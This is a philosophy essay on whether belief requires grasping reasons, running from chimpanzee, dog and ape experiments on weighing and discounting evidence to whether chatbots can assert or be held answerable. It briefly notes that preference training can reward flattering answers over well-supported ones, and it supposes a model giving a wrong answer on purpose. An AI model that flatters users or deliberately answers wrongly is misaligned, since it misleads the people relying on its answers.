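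A more promising reply is that people enter the space of reasons by degrees. A child of two who says "Doggy gone" and looks behind the sofa understands a little about what counts in favour of what, and she will understand more at four. Her beliefs could become fuller as her understanding grows. The reply also suits people who have lost some of their ability to reason, since they may keep much of what they learned. But it gives the woman at the door no beliefs if she never began to learn, and Tumulty sets aside people whose impairments are so severe that this kind of upbringing could not start. It also gives the one-year-old no beliefs unless she already understands a little. If she does because she responds to what she sees and looks where she last saw the toy, then many animals understand a little too. Experiments that give children and apes the same task can show how much they differ, but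 they can't settle whether a one-year-old has no beliefs or simple ones.

### A capacity that need not be used

On the strongest version of the grasp requirement, a believer must have the *capacity* to reflect but needn't use it every time. This is McDowell's position, and Boghossian says something similar about automatic inferences. A logician may have relied all her life on the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". If she comes to think that the rule fails for certain complicated sentences, she can resolve to stop using it for them, and with care she may succeed. We can hold her responsible for how she reasons because she can change it, even if she usually reasons without thinking about rules.

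This answers the regress, at least as an objection to the grasp requirement. Nadia can ask whether the wet street is a good reason, and then whether her reason for thinking so is a good one, but she doesn't have to answer all these questions before she believes that it has rained. Similarly, anyone who can count can add one to any number without having counted through all the numbers. The reply also covers Ben, who changes his mind on Main Street without reflecting but could have reflected. And it is compatible with the choice blindness experiments, since people can have a capacity but use it badly.

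Requiring only the capacity for reflection doesn't answer the objection about the one-year-old and the woman at the door, because they lack that capacity. A defender can deny that they have beliefs and call their states something else, but the requirement has too little independent support to justify this.

It is also unclear how an unused capacity to reflect could make the difference between believing and not believing. Kornblith argued that if a belief about reasons is "merely a by-stander to reasoning", it can't be what makes the reasoning genuine. Something similar seems true of a capacity to reflect. Suppose a dog on its usual route home finds the gate shut and goes round by the lane, and Ben sees that the road is blocked and takes another street. Neither reflects, and what each has learned about the route explains what each does. Flores also relies on a capacity that may go unused,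 but it is the belief's own capacity to change when the evidence does, and the dog's state has that too. Ben's capacity to reflect gives him a further way of changing his mind.

That further capacity matters to whether we can blame Ben for a bad decision. A pilot who could take over from the autopilot is responsible for the flight even if she never touches the controls, but the autopilot keeps the plane level whether or not she is watching. Boyle would object that a person isn't an autopilot with a pilot on board, but his view gives Ben a special kind of belief without denying that the dog has beliefs.

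## What experiments show about animals and evidence

Melis and Monsó accept for the sake of argument that believers must be able to reflect, and try to show that some animals may meet this standard. Their case rests on undermining defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the grounds for a belief, such as the news that the kitchen clock has stopped.

They argue that responding properly to such news involves assessing one's evidence but, unlike surprise as Davidson describes it, does not involve thinking about one's own beliefs. A creature without language might therefore be able to do it.

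Because an animal may just lose interest in a bad informant, Melis and Monsó propose a harder test, in which the bad informant gives a new kind of signal in a new setting. If the animal ignores this signal the first time but follows it when a reliable informant gives it, the animal seems to remember which informant to trust.

### Noticing that one might be wrong

Many animals seem able to tell when they don't know enough. Melis and Monsó cite Hampton's 2001 finding that rhesus macaques decline memory tests when they can't remember the relevant information. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees pick one of two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted it more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. Other animals look for information they lack. *Peek a boo! Information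 seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* explains that researchers disagree about whether these animals know what they don't know or are only responding to uncertainty.

In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) tested how 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds responded when new evidence contradicted a belief they already had. Participants looked through windows into two boxes and picked the one with the bigger reward. The experimenter then turned the boxes to reveal a second window in each. On some trials the second view matched the first, and on others, lenses made the bigger reward look like the smaller one. Participants could choose again at once, or look into the boxes from above before choosing.

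When the two views conflicted, the apes and the five-year-olds looked from above more often, but the three-year-olds didn't. In these cases, participants were also more likely to look first into the box the new view had *not* favoured, which suggests they hadn't simply swapped one belief for another.

In a second study, the contradiction came from a partner who picked the other box. This time both groups of children looked again, whereas the 17 apes mostly ignored the disagreement. When the apes had no information of their own, they followed the partner's choice 63 per cent of the time, so they had been paying attention to the partner.

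O'Madagain and colleagues conclude that the apes were examining the reasons for their beliefs. Melis and Monsó are more cautious, and I think they are right. An ape that has two conflicting views of a reward may be looking again only to find out which reward is bigger. The results also show that it is risky to infer from one failure that a creature lacks an ability. The three-year-olds didn't recheck when two views conflicted, but they did when a partner disagreed with them.

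### Weighing two clues

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In the first, a chimpanzee received a clue that there was food in one of two boxes and chose a box. It then received a clue in favour of the other box and chose again. One clue was strong (the experimenter turned the box round to show the chimpanzee food through a glass pane) and the other was weak (the experimenter only shook the box to make something rattle).

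An example with invented numbers shows what a rational chimpanzee would do. Suppose the food is at first equally likely to be in the first box, A, or the second box, B. Suppose also that the chimpanzee is nine times as likely to see food in a box if the food really is there than if it is in the other box, but only twice as likely to hear a rattle. These figures, nine and two, are called likelihood ratios. Each new clue multiplies the odds that the food is in the box it points to by the clue's ratio.

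- If the chimpanzee first sees food in A, the odds on A rise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1. A rattle from B then brings them down to 9 to 2. The probability that the food is in A is now 9/11, or about 82 per cent, so the chimpanzee should stay with A.
- If it first hears a rattle from A, the odds on A rise to 2 to 1. The sight of food in B then changes them to 2 to 9. The probability that the food is in A is now 2/11, or about 18 per cent, so the chimpanzee should switch to B.

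The chimpanzees broadly followed this pattern. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a talk given in June 2026, reports that they were more likely to switch when the weak clue came first (χ² = 14.03, p < .001). In the second experiment, the rattle was now the strong clue and a trail of food leading to the box was the weak one. The result was the same (χ² = 20.52, p < .001), so the chimpanzees weren't applying a fixed rule about rattles.

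The chimpanzees might still have got the right answer without weighing one clue against the other. The team compared several models of how they chose, described in the data notes for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025). The table shows what each model predicts for the second choice.

| Model | What the second choice depends on | Strong clue first | Weak clue first |
|---|---|---|---|
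| Rational choice | Both clues together | Stay | Switch |
| Cue saliency | Only the stronger clue | Stay | Switch |
| Perseveration | Only the first clue | Stay | Stay |
| Recency | Only the latest clue | Switch | Switch |
| Null | Neither clue | Chance | Chance |

The results count against the last three models, but a chimpanzee that noticed only the more striking clue would behave much like a rational one. The third experiment distinguishes the two. Each chimpanzee saw food in one box, heard a rattle from another and had no clue about a third. The experimenter then took away the box with the visible food. A chimpanzee that had noticed only the more striking clue would have to guess between the other two, but the chimpanzees consistently chose the box that had rattled. They had evidently remembered the weaker clue even though a better one had been available.

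In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzee heard food in one box, saw evidence of food in the other, and chose between them. It then heard the first box again. Sometimes the experimenter repeated the rattle, which added no new evidence, and sometimes the chimpanzee heard another piece of food drop in. *The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) reports that repeating the rattle didn't make the chimpanzees more likely to choose that box. ScienceAlert reports that they responded more to the new sound. Someone who doesn't count the same evidence twice would respond this way. But a second drop may also mean more food in the box, which would make it more attractive even to a chimpanzee that had never considered whether the evidence was new.

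Jan Engelmann, one of the team, told Krywko that many other animals would probably pass the first two experiments. He thinks the fourth and fifth show a more reflective kind of rationality, which he expects to find only in chimpanzees and perhaps bonobos.

### The picture of an apple and the stone in the box

The fifth experiment tested undermining defeaters. The chimpanzee received a weak clue for one box and a strong clue for the other. After it chose the box with the strong clue, the experimenter revealed something about that clue and let the chimpanzee choose again.

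In the visual version, the strong clue was the sight of food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a pane with a picture of an apple stuck to it or, for comparison, a clear pane. In the sound version, the strong clue was a rattle, and the experimenter then took out of the box either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't have.

The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear pane or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), and the effect was about the same for sights and sounds. In the example with likelihood ratios, the sight of food in A and a rattle from B put the odds on A at 9 to 2. If what looked like food in A turns out to be a picture, the sight no longer counts as evidence, so the odds on A fall to 1 to 2, a probability of 1/3. The chimpanzee should then switch to B, although it has learned nothing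 new about B.

The chimpanzees might simply dislike boxes with stones in them. To check this, the team ran further trials in which the chimpanzees saw the stone or the picture without any earlier clue. However, these trials came after the main ones, by which time a chimpanzee might have learned that a stone means no food. Avoiding the box then wouldn't show that it had disliked stones from the start.

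Reports differ on how many chimpanzees took part. The conference abstract gives 15 for the first two experiments and 22 for the one with the picture and the stone, which it numbers third because it leaves out two of the five. Krywko writes that 20 chimpanzees took part in all five, that they followed the evidence about 80 per cent of the time, and that about 18 of the 20 showed the expected pattern. But 20 can't have taken part in all five if only 15 were in the first two. The abstract's numbers are probably more reliable because they are specific to each experiment, and Krywko's 20 may be a rough overall figure.

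The abstract also describes a newer study, in which 22 chimpanzees chose a box with or without evidence and then watched a competitor choose the other one. They could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when they couldn't see what it was. They changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round (z = 2.02, p = .043). This result is fairly weak, and the comparison varies both the chimpanzee's own evidence and the competitor's. A chimpanzee might give up a guess more readily than something it has seen, whatever the competitor knows. Engelmann told Krywko that the chimpanzees followed another chimpanzee only when it had better evidence. That would be a more impressive finding, but the comparison in the abstract doesn't establish it.

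The new result is compatible with the apes' indifference to disagreement in O'Madagain's study, because those apes had seen for themselves where the reward went. When they had seen nothing, they tended to follow the partner.

### The Acquisition Problem

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, like Melis and Monsó's idea but don't think the experiments they cite support it. They object that an animal usually finds out that a source is unreliable by following it and finding that it was wrong. Each disappointment is an overriding defeater, and a run of them can change the animal's behaviour through simple association. If the animal later ignores the source, we have no more reason to think that it has judged the source unreliable than that it has formed a bad association with it. Niederl and Virányi call this the Acquisition Problem.

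In a 2015 experiment by Takaoka and colleagues, a person pointed to a container that had food in it, and dogs followed the gesture. The person then pointed to an empty one. When the same person later pointed correctly again, the dogs tended not to follow. But if a new person did the pointing at that stage, the dogs followed, so they hadn't just grown tired of the game. Melis and Monsó think the dogs may have judged that one person was unreliable and the other wasn't. Niederl and Virányi reply that the dogs had come to associate the first person's pointing with an empty container. They had no such association with the new person, so they followed the pointing as dogs generally do.

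The reply works well here because nothing important changed between training and the test. In both, the same person made the same gesture about the same kind of reward.

The lens experiment that Krachun and colleagues published in 2016 is less convincing. Chimpanzees chose between a large grape that looked small through one lens and a small grape that looked large through another. All of them learned to take the one that looked smaller. Melis and Monsó infer that the chimpanzees understood that the grapes only seemed to be those sizes. Niederl and Virányi suggest that they followed a simpler rule, to avoid the grape that looked bigger through the lenses. The chimpanzees could have learned this rule from a few disappointing choices.

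However, chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn to choose a smaller amount of food in order to get a larger one. The task with the lenses may be easier because the chimpanzee gets the grape it chooses and not the other one. But it still has to resist the grape that looks bigger, so Niederl and Virányi need to explain why it learns to do this so quickly.

In a 1988 experiment on vervet monkeys, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth did change the signal. Vervets give a "wrr" call when another group appears nearby and a "chutter" during aggressive encounters with another group. The researchers repeatedly played one monkey's "wrr" through a hidden loudspeaker when no other group was there. The listeners soon paid little attention to it, although they still responded to other monkeys. They then also dismissed that monkey's "chutter" fairly quickly. This is closer to what Melis and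 Monsó want, but they admit that the monkeys only paid less attention to the new call and didn't ignore it from the start. The two calls also have similar meanings, so an association with one might have spread to the other.

Melis had already helped run a more direct test. *Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated the screen that hid a reward, while another was right only half the time. Both signalled first by crouching behind a screen, then by lifting a container above it, and finally by seeming to make a noise there. Participants who had learned whom to trust should have been wary of the unreliable person as soon as the signal changed.

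Neither the children nor the animals treated the reliable person differently from the unreliable one, even in later tasks where they could choose between them. They picked the reliable person 49.78 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. All three groups did become less willing to follow anyone's signals during the experiment. Blakey and colleagues suggest that the participants may have judged the two people together to be an unreliable source, but they may equally have become unsure what to do in a long and complicated task. Adults do respond selectively to unreliable sources, according to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*.

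Because the two-year-olds failed, it is hard to use this result against dogs in particular. Many two-year-olds can tell you that the ball is under the sofa, but anyone who treats the test as a test for belief has to say that these children don't believe it.

Blakey and colleagues also make a point that partly answers Niederl and Virányi. If reflective thinking develops out of unreflective responses to evidence, there will presumably always be some unreflective explanation of what a subject does. We can't demand that an experiment rule out every such explanation, because nobody would pass, not even adults. But Niederl and Virányi ask only for some reason to prefer one explanation to the other, and they apply the same standard to explanations in terms of association. So their argument doesn't show that the dogs were relying on association.

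### Does the problem extend to the chimpanzees?

In a footnote, Niederl and Virányi say essentially the same complaint arguably applies to the experiments by Schleihauf and colleagues. They say the new evidence given to the chimpanzees overrode their earlier evidence rather than undermining it, because it made the earlier evidence irrelevant instead of merely casting doubt on it.

I don't think this is right as it stands. A stopped clock's reading is irrelevant to what time it is, but learning that the clock has stopped is still an undermining defeater. The stone is similar, since it explains the rattle but doesn't rule out an apple in the box.

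The chimpanzee case also doesn't quite fit the Acquisition Problem. The dogs could discover that a person was unreliable only by being misled several times, but the experimenter can show a chimpanzee in a moment that the rattle came from a stone. The chimpanzees could still have relied on association, because each had several trials and could learn from the outcomes to change boxes when a stone appeared. Each chimpanzee's behaviour the first time it saw a stone is therefore the best evidence.

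A better objection, close to the one in the footnote, is that the chimpanzee may first have believed that the thing in the box was food and then, on seeing the stone, that it was a stone. This would be an ordinary change of mind, like the gazelle's about the waterhole, and wouldn't require thinking of the rattle as evidence. The probability of finding food in the box falls to zero if the chimpanzee concludes that the box contains no food, and to 1/3 if it only loses its reason for choosing the box. It should switch in both cases, so we can't tell from an experiment with two boxes which happened.

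A third box could help show whether the chimpanzee only disregards the rattle or concludes that A is empty. Suppose the chimpanzee hears a loud rattle from A, gets a weaker clue that the food is in B and gets no clue about C. The experimenter takes a stone out of A and then removes B. If the stone only means that the rattle is no longer evidence of food, A and C are equally likely to contain the food, and the chimpanzee should have no preference. If the chimpanzee now thinks that A is empty, it should choose C.

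Even a chimpanzee that passed this test might not be assessing its evidence. Hofmann's *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat* discusses Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan's account, on which believing something for a good reason takes the competence to revise the belief if the reason stops being good enough. This competence is a kind of know-how and doesn't seem to require beliefs about reasons. Melis and Monsó could answer that a stone bears on where the food is only through the rattle, so the chimpanzee has to connect the stone with the rattle. It does, but it could do so by thinking that the stone made the noise, which is a thought about what caused a sound, not about whether the sound was a good reason to believe something.

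This seems to me the most likely explanation of the fifth experiment. It credits the chimpanzees with much more than association, since they have to work out what they heard or saw earlier from what they are looking at now. Christopher Krupenye, an animal cognition researcher who wasn't involved in the study, takes a similar view in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. He thinks the results show complex awareness, not just simple emotional responses, but he is agnostic about what the chimpanzees' thoughts contain.

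### Two ways round the problem

Niederl and Virányi suggest two kinds of experiment that would avoid the Acquisition Problem. In the first, an animal learns about an informant by watching how others treat her. People can learn about an informant by being told. If you tell me that Amy's weather forecasts are unreliable, I don't have to be misled by one to find out. A dog might instead see other dogs ignore someone's pointing. If it then ignored her too, it couldn't be because she had misled it. It might still be copying the other dogs, so it would be best to test it with a signal that it hadn't seen them ignore.

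In the second, an animal chooses between a transparent tunnel and an opaque one, both of which lead to food. The difference between the tunnels becomes a reason to take the opaque one only when a competitor is watching. Niederl and Virányi therefore call the competitor's presence a higher-order reason, meaning one that changes how much another fact counts in favour of doing something. The animal would learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately, so that it had no chance to associate them with one another before its first real choice.

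Animals may well pass the normative test for belief. Melis and Monsó describe a study by Karg and colleagues in which chimpanzees had to steal food from a human competitor. Two containers had lids that looked the same, but the chimpanzees knew that one lid was opaque and the other see-through. They preferred the container with the opaque lid. Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Canine perspective taking*, found something similar in dogs. The dogs first explored a place where a person could see only one of two plates of food. Later, when the dogs could hear the person nearby but not see her, they stole from the plate that she wouldn't have been able to see.

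But it isn't clear that passing would show a grasp of reasons. The animal may simply want to avoid being seen and know that the opaque tunnel will hide it. Niederl and Virányi hold that responding to a higher-order reason is just responding to a change in what counts in favour of what, but this makes such reasons very common. When it rains, the shelter under a tree becomes a reason to go there. On this view, a cow that goes to the tree only when it rains is responding to a higher-order reason, but few people would conclude that it can think about reasons. The tunnels also test reasons for acting, whereas the grasp requirement is about reasons for believing.

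### Could any behaviour be enough?

Melis and Monsó point out that comparative psychologists take for granted that animals have beliefs and ask what animals do with them. No one designed these experiments to test that assumption, so they can't show whether a chimpanzee's view about the food is open to assessment in the way that a belief is. Researchers already assume that it is when they say that a chimpanzee has made a mistake.

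The experiments show that chimpanzees are evidence-responsive to a higher degree than the argument about Malcolm's dog required. Chimpanzees take account of how strong a clue is, remember a weaker clue when a better one disappears, and give up a clue when something else explains it. The simpler abilities seem to be widespread among animals. It is still an open question whether any animal recognises evidence as a reason. The best evidence that one does is that chimpanzees switched after the stone and the picture, but this may only show that they understand what causes a noise or an appearance.

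No result of this kind would satisfy Brandom, because a chimpanzee choosing between boxes isn't answerable to anyone for its choice. Hanna Schleihauf told Scientific American that what makes humans special is that "We give and ask for reasons." The vervet experiment comes closer to meeting Brandom's condition, since the monkeys gave less credit to a caller who had been wrong. But the caller was a loudspeaker, so we can't know whether a real monkey would have tried to win back the others' trust. Suppose one did, by leading the others to the rival group, and they then went back to heeding her calls. If they did this with many different calls, and also objected when someone ignored a good one, it would be hard to deny that they were keeping score. Brandom could accept this and say that the monkeys had a simple language. Behaviour could therefore meet his condition, but only the behaviour of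 a group.

McDowell requires the ability to step back from an inclination and ask whether there is good enough reason for it, which an individual could do alone. The apes that looked into the boxes again before choosing seem to have done something like this. McDowell can say that they were only wondering about the rewards, and the experiments with the stone don't rule this out either. Hofmann distinguishes evidence that a reason is a bad one from evidence that a belief isn't properly based on a reason, as when you realise that you accepted a rumour about a colleague because you dislike him. The second kind of evidence is about your own believing, so responding to it would be much closer to what McDowell has in mind. But it is hard to see how an experimenter could present such evidence to an ape.

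McDowell doesn't need to dispute the results, because he already accepts that animals respond to reasons, though not to reasons as such. If he said that only an explicit question in words could count as stepping back, no experiment on apes could bear on his claim. The experiments are more awkward for someone who makes his condition a requirement for all belief. That person would have to say that a chimpanzee can weigh a rattling sound against the sight of an apple, discover that the apple is a picture and change its mind, all without believing anything about where the food is.

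## Whether language models can be answerable for what they say

A chimpanzee can change its choice of box when a stone explains a rattle, but nobody can ask it why it chose that box. Language models give reasons fluently, and the dispute is about whether those reasons bind them. Suppose Maya asks a chatbot whether the bridge near her house is open, and it writes that the bridge is closed until Monday. When she asks how it knows, it cites a council notice. She points out that the notice is a year old. The chatbot withdraws its claim but adds that the bridge may still be closed, since the notice's age doesn't show that the bridge is open.

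Nadia could have responded in the same way when Tom mentioned the street cleaners. The chatbot even treats the date correctly, as an undermining defeater rather than proof that the bridge is open. But was it ever committed to the claim that the bridge was closed, so that it had something to withdraw? If not, Brandom would have to conclude that it has no beliefs either, because he thinks claiming and believing make sense only together. Shah and Velleman could separate the two, because on their view a dog has beliefs even though it isn't answerable to anyone.

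Hernandez Flowerman's argument is about belief, and she extends it to intentions. Hernandez Flowerman sorts theories of belief into those that deny any norm of belief, those that accept one only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, and those that give the norm a stronger role. She calls the second group "mere constitutivist" and the third "normativist", and she argues that language models, given their structure, can't have beliefs on either. An argument of this kind needs three premises:

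1. A state is a belief only if the norm of belief applies to it.
2. The norm applies only to the states of certain kinds of system.
3. Language models, because of how they are built, are not systems of those kinds.

If the norm is an ought, the second premise is plausible, but it may also exclude dogs and one-year-olds. If the norm belongs only to the concept of belief, much depends on what the concept requires of the believer. Shah and Velleman require only that the state regard something as true and respond to evidence to some extent. On their account, the third premise is a claim about what training does to a model, which varies from model to model.

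Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs with a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of saying how things are. A model trained only to continue text fails this condition, but a model with further training for correctness, or for sticking to its sources, may meet it. Their subject is speech, but if training can give a model's sentences this function, it could presumably give the same function to the inner states that produce them. A merely conceptual norm therefore seems to count much more against belief in models trained only to continue text than in models with the further training, which include nearly all the chatbots people use.

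### Patterns and rules

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" uses Brandom's theory to argue that language models don't understand language. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, endorses the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a claim is to follow the norms that settle what it implies, what supports it and what it rules out.
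2. Behaving in a way that fits a norm is not enough for following it.
3. Training makes models fit patterns in how words occur together, and does no more than that.
4. So models don't understand what they write, and they don't assert it either.

Premise 2 comes from Brandom's objection to regularism. But that objection applies to people too, because Maya's past use of "closed" fits any number of rules. If she follows one of them and the chatbot doesn't, the difference must lie in something other than their behaviour. Sambrotta finds this difference in how people learn to talk. Adults treat what a child says as right or wrong, and treat her as committed to it, so that she has to defend it or give it up. Sambrotta accepts that developers also correct models, but holds that the norms a model learns remain statistical.

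The usual method of correction has three stages, which Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe. People rank several answers to the same question. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. For each pair of answers, the reward model's error is

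−ln σ(*r*<sub>w</sub> − *r*<sub>l</sub>)

where *r*<sub>w</sub> is its score for the answer people preferred, *r*<sub>l</sub> is its score for the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose people prefer an answer that admits the council notice is out of date to one that insists the bridge is closed. If the reward model scores the first answer 2 and the second 1, its error is about 0.31. If it has the scores the wrong way round, the error is about 1.31, and training pushes it harder to change.

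A person who ranks one answer above another *because* an old notice is poor evidence is applying a norm of inference. A network trained on such rankings stores the result as changes to many numbers, but a child's brain also stores what she learns as physical changes that aren't themselves norms. Calling what the model learns "statistical" describes the mechanism but doesn't settle what standard the mechanism has come to meet.

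Ranking is still a limited form of correction. It records what people like, so an answer that flatters Maya may beat one that is better supported. The person ranking also doesn't ask the model to defend its answer, whereas a child who says it's raining can be sent to the window to look, and can come back and argue. Developers also reward models for writing code that passes tests, which is a stricter standard than preference. But testing code doesn't involve holding anyone answerable for it, so Sambrotta could fairly say that this training brings the model no closer to a practice of giving reasons.

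It is unclear, though, how much the manner of learning should matter. A girl who had learned a second language entirely from a neighbour's radio, without ever being corrected in it, would still make a claim when she first used it to tell someone that the bridge is closed. Sambrotta can answer that she had already learned what claiming is in her first language. If so, she could carry the relevant skill over from one language to another, and we need a reason to think that it can't be acquired in a different way.

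In "Sapience without Sentience" (*Asian Journal of Philosophy*, April 2026), Ryan Simonelli uses Brandom's framework to argue for a more generous view of models. If Brandom's parrot doesn't understand "red" because it hasn't mastered the inferences that give the word its meaning, a system that had mastered them might understand the word without being sentient. Human writing contains enormous numbers of inferences, good and bad, so a system could in principle acquire this mastery from text.

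A person blind from birth can know that scarlet things are red, that nothing is red and green all over, and that ripe tomatoes are usually red. She can't report colours by looking, which for Brandom is also part of how people use colour words, but she can rely on others for that, and nobody thinks she is only making noises when she talks about colour. A language model with a camera could also report some colours itself.

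Arai and Tsugawa also think Brandom's theory suits language models, because it explains meaning by public norms and doesn't first require us to find intentions or consciousness in the speaker. They propose a consensus theory of truth for models, based on interaction with people and training by feedback. This proposal is less attractive, because if everyone who ranked the answers was wrong about whether Maya can drive across the bridge, their agreement won't help her. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's philosophy and the way models process language.

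Sambrotta replies to views like Simonelli's that nothing can have sapience without any accountability. This follows Brandom, who requires commitment as well as inferential skill, but it moves the dispute away from training. A critic could accept that the chatbot has mastered the inferences about bridges and notices and still deny that it owes Maya anything. Leighton defends this combination in *Do LLMs Speak?*. He thinks models are responsive to norms, since they adjust their answers and repair mistakes in ways that keep a conversation going, but do not own norms, since they don't treat their claims as commitments others can hold them to.

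### Is anyone speaking?

Some philosophers think the question of commitment doesn't arise for language models, because nothing they do could count as speaking. Speaking is an action, they argue, and action requires intentions. One version of the argument draws on Kant's contrast between mechanisms and organisms. A watch serves the purpose its maker gave it, but even a bacterium has a goal of its own, because it keeps itself alive. On this view, a system with no goals of its own can malfunction, but it can't give a wrong answer on purpose. A police officer can misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong number, while a machine that only predicts the most likely output could only misread it.

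This test is helpful, but language models don't obviously fail it. If a model answered a question correctly in one setting and wrongly in another because the wrong answer served some end, "malfunction" would be a poor description. The Kantian can object that the end came from the developers and so isn't the model's own, but people get many of their ends from their parents and from evolution, and those ends are still their own. It is also hard to see why something would have to keep a cell membrane in repair to make claims about bridges.

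Anandi Hattiangadi, a critic of the truth norm, goes further in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, written with Anders Schoubye. They argue that words have meaning only if they are produced with the right intentions, which models lack. They accept that people can still acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models produce. Leighton objects that maps and diagrams have content although they intend nothing, but a defender of intentions will reply that mapmakers have intentions. Leighton's better example is a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker means something by intending the audience to respond in a certain way, to recognise that intention, and to respond partly because they recognise it. Few two-year-olds have such complex intentions, yet we understand the child's request.

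Young children are also a problem for Tiehen's argument in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. Tiehen argues that speech acts require an understanding of other minds, that this understanding is a causal theory, and that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. Even if he is right about models, his argument implies that most three-year-olds can't perform speech acts either, if "theory of mind" includes the understanding that others can have false beliefs. If the term means something simpler, we would have to look again at whether models lack it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, deliberately adopts the approach to belief and desire that is most favourable to models, but still credits them with only a limited range of mental states and a single type of intentional action. They would still be agents on this account, though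 very limited ones.

Someone who thinks that chatbots inform people much as speakers do could say that chatbots make "quasi-assertions" rather than assertions. Passengers can learn a train's platform from a recorded announcement, for example, just as they would from a member of staff. Almotahari (2025) argues against this move in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. He says that people paradigmatically pass on knowledge by cooperating, which requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. He holds that anyone who can assert must be able to pass on knowledge in this way. Since language models can't have discursive respect, he concludes that they can't assert.

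Almotahari argues on moral grounds that language models can't have this kind of respect for us. If two people are engaged in a joint project and one shows the other this respect, the other owes it in return, and would be mooching if she took the benefit and gave nothing back. We don't owe such respect to language models, so they don't have it for us.

Almotahari requires only the ability to cooperate, so a bored railway clerk who tells you the platform without caring whether you catch the train is not a counterexample. The argument is weakest where it infers what models are like from what we owe them. Suppose a model reliably took account of what Maya wanted to know and shaped its answers to suit. Someone unsure whether Maya owed the model anything could hardly settle whether it was doing this by first deciding that she owed it nothing. Almotahari can reply that real respect takes more than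 adjusting answers to a person's aims. But then that further requirement has to explain why the debt arises, and we need to be able to check whether a model meets it without relying on our views about the debt.

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose that chatbots make proto-assertions, something between assertion and noise. As Sambrotta describes their view, assertion comes in degrees, and chatbots are at a similar point on the scale to children who are starting to talk. This accommodates both sides of the dispute, because a toddler who says "Doggy gone" is doing more than a parrot but can't yet defend what she says. Sambrotta rejects the comparison because he thinks toddlers partly grasp norms of inference, whereas models respond to norms of another kind. He calls the models' outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the outward form of assertion without the commitments. In his view, users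 join in a sort of make-believe, treating the outputs as if a responsible speaker had produced them.

The comparison with toddlers does seem wrong, but for a different reason. Maya's chatbot could explain why an old notice is weak evidence, which is far beyond a two-year-old. But the child has a stake in the conversation, which the chatbot may lack. She wants the dog back, and she'll be upset if her father keeps sending her to the wrong room. If skill in reasoning and having a stake can vary independently, a single scale from babble to assertion can't place models correctly.

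According to Belshaw in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, the philosopher Pete Wolfendale compares the outputs of models to rumours. A rumour comes from a diffuse social process and needn't express any one person's intention, but people can understand it, question it and trace where it came from. Wolfendale adds that most people who talk about black holes rely on experts and have had no contact with one, so models might likewise inherit some content from the community whose language they learn. He denies that current models have beliefs or intentions, and he thinks people differ from them because others can ask us for our reasons and reshape our views. But unlike a rumour, the chatbot can reply when Maya queries the date on the notice, so any difference here between models and people must be in what happens after the reply.

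### The next morning

Maya returns to the chatbot the next day. It has no record of their conversation, so nothing she established the day before has any effect. It tells her again that the bridge is closed until Monday, citing the same notice. If a person did this, Maya would be exasperated and would stop asking them after a few mornings.

A man with severe amnesia is in nearly this position. He may tell his nurse that it's Tuesday, accept her correction, and repeat the claim ten minutes later. We still think he claimed it was Tuesday, and that for those few minutes he had to answer her objection or give the claim up. So a speaker can be answerable for a short time without a lasting memory, and within one conversation the chatbot keeps track of what it has written at least as well as he keeps track of what he has said.

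But the man is in only one conversation at a time. While the chatbot tells Maya that the bridge is closed, the same network may be telling her neighbour Omar that it's open. If the speaker is the network, it has made incompatible claims and nobody can notice. If each conversation has its own speaker, as Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion about separate agents would allow, there is no contradiction, but Maya's speaker disappears when she closes the window, and so do any obligations it had to her.

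Whether a language model can be answerable for what it says depends on how people set it up. Suppose a council runs a model as an agent for a year to manage its road notices. The agent keeps a log of every closure it announces. When drivers complain that a notice is wrong, it checks the complaint against the log. It must withdraw a notice before it can issue another that conflicts with it. The agent persists through the year and, unlike a filing cabinet, uses the old notices it keeps to decide what to do next, so what it announced in March limits what it can consistently announce in April.

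Then in June the council replaces the network with a newer one and keeps the log. The new network could be bound by the old one's notices, just as a new minister is bound by treaties that a predecessor signed. But we say that the *country* made the treaty. By the same reasoning, the road notices might be the council's commitments all along, and the agent only the means by which it makes them.

### A penalty that matters

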